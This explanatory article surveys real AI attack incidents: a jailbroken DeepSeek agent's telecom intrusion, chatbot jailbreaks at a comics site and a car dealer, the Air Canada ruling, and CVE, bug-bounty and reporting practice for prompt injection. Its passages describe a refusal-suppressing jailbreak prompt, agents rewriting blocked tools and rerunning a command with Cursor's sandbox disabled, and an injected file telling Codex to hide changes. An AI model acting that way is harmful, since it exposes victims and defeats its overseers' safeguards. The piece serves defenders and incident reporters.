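Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a human attacker, though the title alone could suggest an agent that broke free and chose its own victim. In November 2026 the non-profit Malbear Labs reported that it had found the attacker's working directory open on the internet, containing more than 70 transcripts of sessions with an agent built on DeepSeek Flash. The attacker, who wrote in Chinese, gave the agent a range of network addresses to attack and put three machines off-limits. Many of the attacker's other messages were as short as "Go on".

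Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, rejected the idea of a rogue AI, saying that the agent did exactly what its operator had set it up to do, according to the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV. Similarly, no outsider tricked the agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, such as the one in Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (2026). "Went rogue" and "was tricked" are therefore different claims.

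Both can be true of one incident. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test of the coding assistant Cursor in which a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked for permission to run the command, and the user agreed by pressing a single key. Cursor's sandbox stopped the command, so the agent made a second attempt with the sandbox disabled, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

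To jailbreak the model, the DeepSeek operator used a prompt roughly 78,000 characters long, which described refusing a request as a malfunction. The transcripts contain no refusals, but that doesn't prove the prompt was necessary. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 describes DeepSeek's guardrails against hacking as very low. In another campaign, which apparently used both DeepSeek and Claude Code, a hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, though the hacking platform may have added its own. To find out how much the long prompt mattered, Malbear would have to give the model the same tasks without it.

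The attacker persuaded the model, but the agent got into the telecom company through software flaws. It used one in the company's Cisco software, then older ones in two other products, with catalogue numbers from 2020 and 2013. It also reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still had its default password. The company's security software blocked two of the agent's tools, but the agent changed its approach after the first block and wrote a replacement after the second.

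Malbear's post doesn't state whether the agent's claims were checked with any victim, or whether the attacker breached all 13 organisations hosted by the telecom. Știrile ProTV nevertheless reports the access to patient records as fact. The evidence from the campaign with the short instructions is better. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* reports that Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's records, and that companies including SharkNinja confirmed they had been hit.

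Cisco released an update in August that fixes its flaw. The telecom can install it, and the telecom's customers can change their default passwords. DeepSeek could train its next model to refuse such work more firmly, but that would not protect a company whose software is still open to other attackers.

> A Chinese-speaking attacker used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to break into a European telecom company through flaws in its software. It is unclear how much data the attacker took.

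### The comic shop and the one-dollar car

In November 2026 the Czech site Lupa.cz described a demonstration by Chema Alonso, a Spanish hacker who is now a vice president at Cloudflare. He asked the customer chatbot on a comics website to write a program that draws a cat. The chatbot, which the operator had told to talk about comics, refused. Alonso then made the request part of a question about choosing a comic, and the chatbot wrote the program.

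According to Lupa.cz, security experts call this "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". Alonso got past only the operator's own rule, like the customer who gets a history essay from the shop's assistant. The model's developer therefore has little to repair, and other customers pay for this ability. The operator could check replies as well as questions, as Alonso recommends, and limit each visitor's usage.

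The cat cost the operator almost nothing. But Alonso also showed that someone could connect other software to such a chatbot and offer its use to more people, while the operator pays for the computing. He told Lupa.cz that the trick works fairly often, depending on the model and the wording, but the article gives no success rate or cost estimate.

> A security expert got a comics website's chatbot to write a computer program at the operator's expense, against the operator's instructions.

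In the best-known case of this kind, news outlets reported in December 2023 that a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had agreed to sell a new Tahoe for one dollar. Chris Bakke, a visitor to the dealer's website, had first told the chatbot to agree with anything a customer wrote and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then offered a dollar for the car, and the chatbot agreed and called it a legally binding offer. Bakke published screenshots, and other people tried similar requests.

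Unlike the comics chatbot, which delivered a program, the dealer's chatbot only wrote a sentence. It had no tool for selling a car, and the dealer didn't honour the offer. The screenshots show that the trick worked at least once, but not what instructions the dealer or its chatbot supplier had given the model. If nobody had told it to avoid making offers, Bakke had no rule to get around.

A visitor told a car dealer's chatbot to agree to everything. It agreed to sell him a car for a dollar, but the dealer didn't go through with the sale.

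### The airline chatbot that nobody attacked

The Guardian's February 2024 headline, "Air Canada ordered to pay customer who was misled by airline's chatbot", is accurate, because the customer was the one who believed something false. But lists of AI failures often put the case beside the one-dollar car, as if the two were alike.

The ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real rule, which didn't allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused the reduction and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed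 and ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal didn't identify which component failed, because Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. A model could have invented the rule, or an employee could have typed it into a prepared answer. To stop the wrong answer, an engineer would need to know which of these happened. The tribunal could rule without knowing because it held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

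Moffatt asked an honest question and relied on the reply. Bakke would have struggled to claim the same, because he had dictated the terms himself. The kitchenware shop's customers who read that they had 90 days to request a refund are in Moffatt's position, even though a stranger planted the number.

> Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong rule for bereavement fares, without any attack, and a tribunal made the airline pay.

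### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker | Entry | Component that failed | Guardrails on | Consequence | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads folder | Unknown author of the file | A text file, probably saved by a browser | The agent's model, which obeyed the file | Folder trust, trained refusals, Forever's software | A blocked installation; code ran only in tests | Users, by avoiding the folder; agent developers and browser makers, by changing their designs |
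| Manus | Salt Labs, as a test | An email | The model, then the safety mechanism | A check for malicious instructions | One harmless line of code ran | Manus's developers |
| DeepSeek | The agent's own operator | A long prompt to the model; software flaws at the telecom | The model's refusals; the telecom's software | Trained refusals; the telecom's security software | Stolen login details; larger claims unconfirmed | The telecom and its customers; DeepSeek, in later models |
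| Comics website | The user, as a demonstration | The chat window | The operator's rule about subjects | That rule; others unknown | Computing at the operator's expense | The website's operator |
| Chevrolet dealer | The user | The chat window | The dealer's instructions, or the model's obedience to them | Unknown | Embarrassment, but no sale | The dealer and its chatbot supplier |
| Air Canada | None | An honest question | Unknown | Unknown; the answer linked to the correct rule | CA$812.02 | Air Canada |

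### Which flaws get a CVE number

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each listed security flaw its own number, so developers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The product's maker often assigns the number. To qualify, a flaw has to be in a product and let somebody break a security rule, for example by reading data they have no right to see.

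Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* describes a typical case, CVE-2025-61260. When Codex's command-line version started, it could load a list of tool servers from a project folder and run the commands in that list without asking the user. Check Point reported this to OpenAI in August 2025, and OpenAI released a fix 13 days later.

The 2026 file in the Downloads folder, like the 2025 file, led Codex to add a server and run an attacker's command, so the victim was no better off. In 2025, ordinary code ran the command every time, and OpenAI could correct that code. The 2026 attack had no faulty line of code to correct, because the model read some English text and wrote the new settings itself, which it did in most attempts.

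Prompt injection can still get a CVE number if the software around the model lacks a check. The security company Rapid7 lists such a case in AgenticMail, a product that gives AI agents their own email addresses. Anyone who emailed a certain inbox could restart the owner's Claude Code session with its permission checks off, and the email's text went into the prompt. The entry lists four packages, the version that fixes each, and the missing check, which should have confirmed that the sender was the owner. A developer can fix this without making the model better at spotting hostile emails.

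Customers may have nothing to install even when a flaw has a CVE number, as with EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. Some serious flaws have no CVE number, such as one in Claude Code that Anthropic fixed in September 2025, which had a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. The BBC journalist's hot dog page wouldn't qualify for one, because he broke no security rule by publishing a false claim on his own website.

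Readers can also use the CVE numbers in a story to work out who has to act. In the DeepSeek case, they all refer to flaws in the software under attack, so the telecom can use them to find what to update. The long jailbreak prompt has no CVE number.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The rules change often, so anyone reporting a flaw should read the current version first. For AI products, the main test has usually been whether an attack can harm someone other than the attacker.

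When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded reports about the content of a model's answers unless they also had a security impact. But it has paid for prompt injection that harms another user. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack on people who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. An attacker who knew only a victim's email address could take over the victim's ChatGPT and search the Drive files for secret keys. OpenAI paid the finders $1,111.

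Google's programme for AI products, which started in October 2025, pays for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or leak a victim's data. It excludes jailbreaks, which Google wants users to report through the product. Microsoft's rules for Copilot have excluded prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Anthropic has treated jailbreaks separately from ordinary security flaws, and has paid for universal jailbreaks in special programmes such as tests of its filters.

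Under these rules, none of the four would pay a customer for getting the shop's assistant to give burglary advice. Someone who makes the assistant send him another customer's address has found a flaw worth reporting, but the shop would have to fix it.

Meta has published unusually detailed figures for its Muse agent's bug bounty, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. It accepted 64 of more than 630 reports and paid roughly $1.2 million. The largest award, $300,000, was for an ordinary login flaw that exposed conversations and access tokens on test machines. Meta paid $90,000 for a prompt injection in which a web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its filters now detect the original attack and 100 variations, but it has not published an independent check or a false-alarm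 rate.

A company can also reject a report because it considers the behaviour intended. According to Willison, Google did this with a report about prompt injection in its programming tool Antigravity. OpenAI gave a related answer to an earlier report about AGENTS.md files. In that attack, as NVIDIA describes it, a compromised code library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for Codex to slow down the user's program and hide the change. OpenAI replied that this added little to the existing risk from compromised libraries. That argument is fairly strong in this case, because the attacker's code was already running on the computer. It would be weaker for the file in the Downloads folder, where the attacker starts with only text.

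Forever's study of built-in browsers found that in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, one click on a file in a hostile project could let that file read any other file on the computer, including login keys. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because users first see a prompt asking whether they trust the project folder. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone accepts the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise.

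The companies have a point if the harm comes from code that the user asked an agent to run. But VS Code and Claude Desktop already limited such pages to the project folder, and the attack worked because the limit didn't cover background scripts. A user who trusts one project hasn't obviously agreed to let it read the whole disk. Anthropic declined the Forever report but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

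### Getting a report to someone who can act on it

Suppose a customer notices that a shop's assistant keeps recommending a rival, and tells the model's original developer that its AI "was tricked". The developer asks the model about kettles, gets a normal answer and closes the report. The retail supplier does the same. A stranger's comment caused the problem, and it stays below the help page, where any of the shop's staff could delete it.

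Even specialists can have trouble working out where to report a flaw. The security blog Embrace The Red reported an earlier Manus flaw in 2025 by writing to customer support, the only channel it could find. Salt Labs reported its finding through Meta's bug bounty programme. SC Media credited Meta with the fix, but in the statement TechRadar quotes, Salt Labs didn't say who fixed the flaw.

A single attack may also need several reports. For the file in the Downloads folder, npm removed the package, and needed only its name and evidence that the code was malicious. But npm couldn't decide whether Codex should edit its own settings, or whether a browser should save files without asking. A report to OpenAI would need the Codex version, the folder's trust setting, the change to the settings file and the number of attempts. A report to the browser's maker would need the web page that saved the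 file, but no details about the model.

Anyone who reports a flaw should also state which rule the attack broke. If the recipient can answer that the product is meant to work that way, the dispute is about the design, and more screenshots of the same behaviour won't settle it.

The shop's support staff have found the comment that recommends the rival. They could send this report to the developer who maintains the shop's help index:

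> On 2 November someone posted a comment below our kettle-care page, where anyone can post without an account, telling the assistant to recommend another shop. The indexing program copied the comment into the help index, and the model followed it, although the system prompt tells the assistant to discuss only our own goods. Both filters were on, but the input filter checks only customers' messages and the output filter doesn't check for other shops' names. The assistant recommended the other shop in 14 of 20 new sessions with the comment in its context and in 0 of 20 without it. Nine customers saw the recommendation, and our logs show no loss of money or data. We ask you to delete the comment from the index and stop indexing comments. We have attached the logs and the model's version number.
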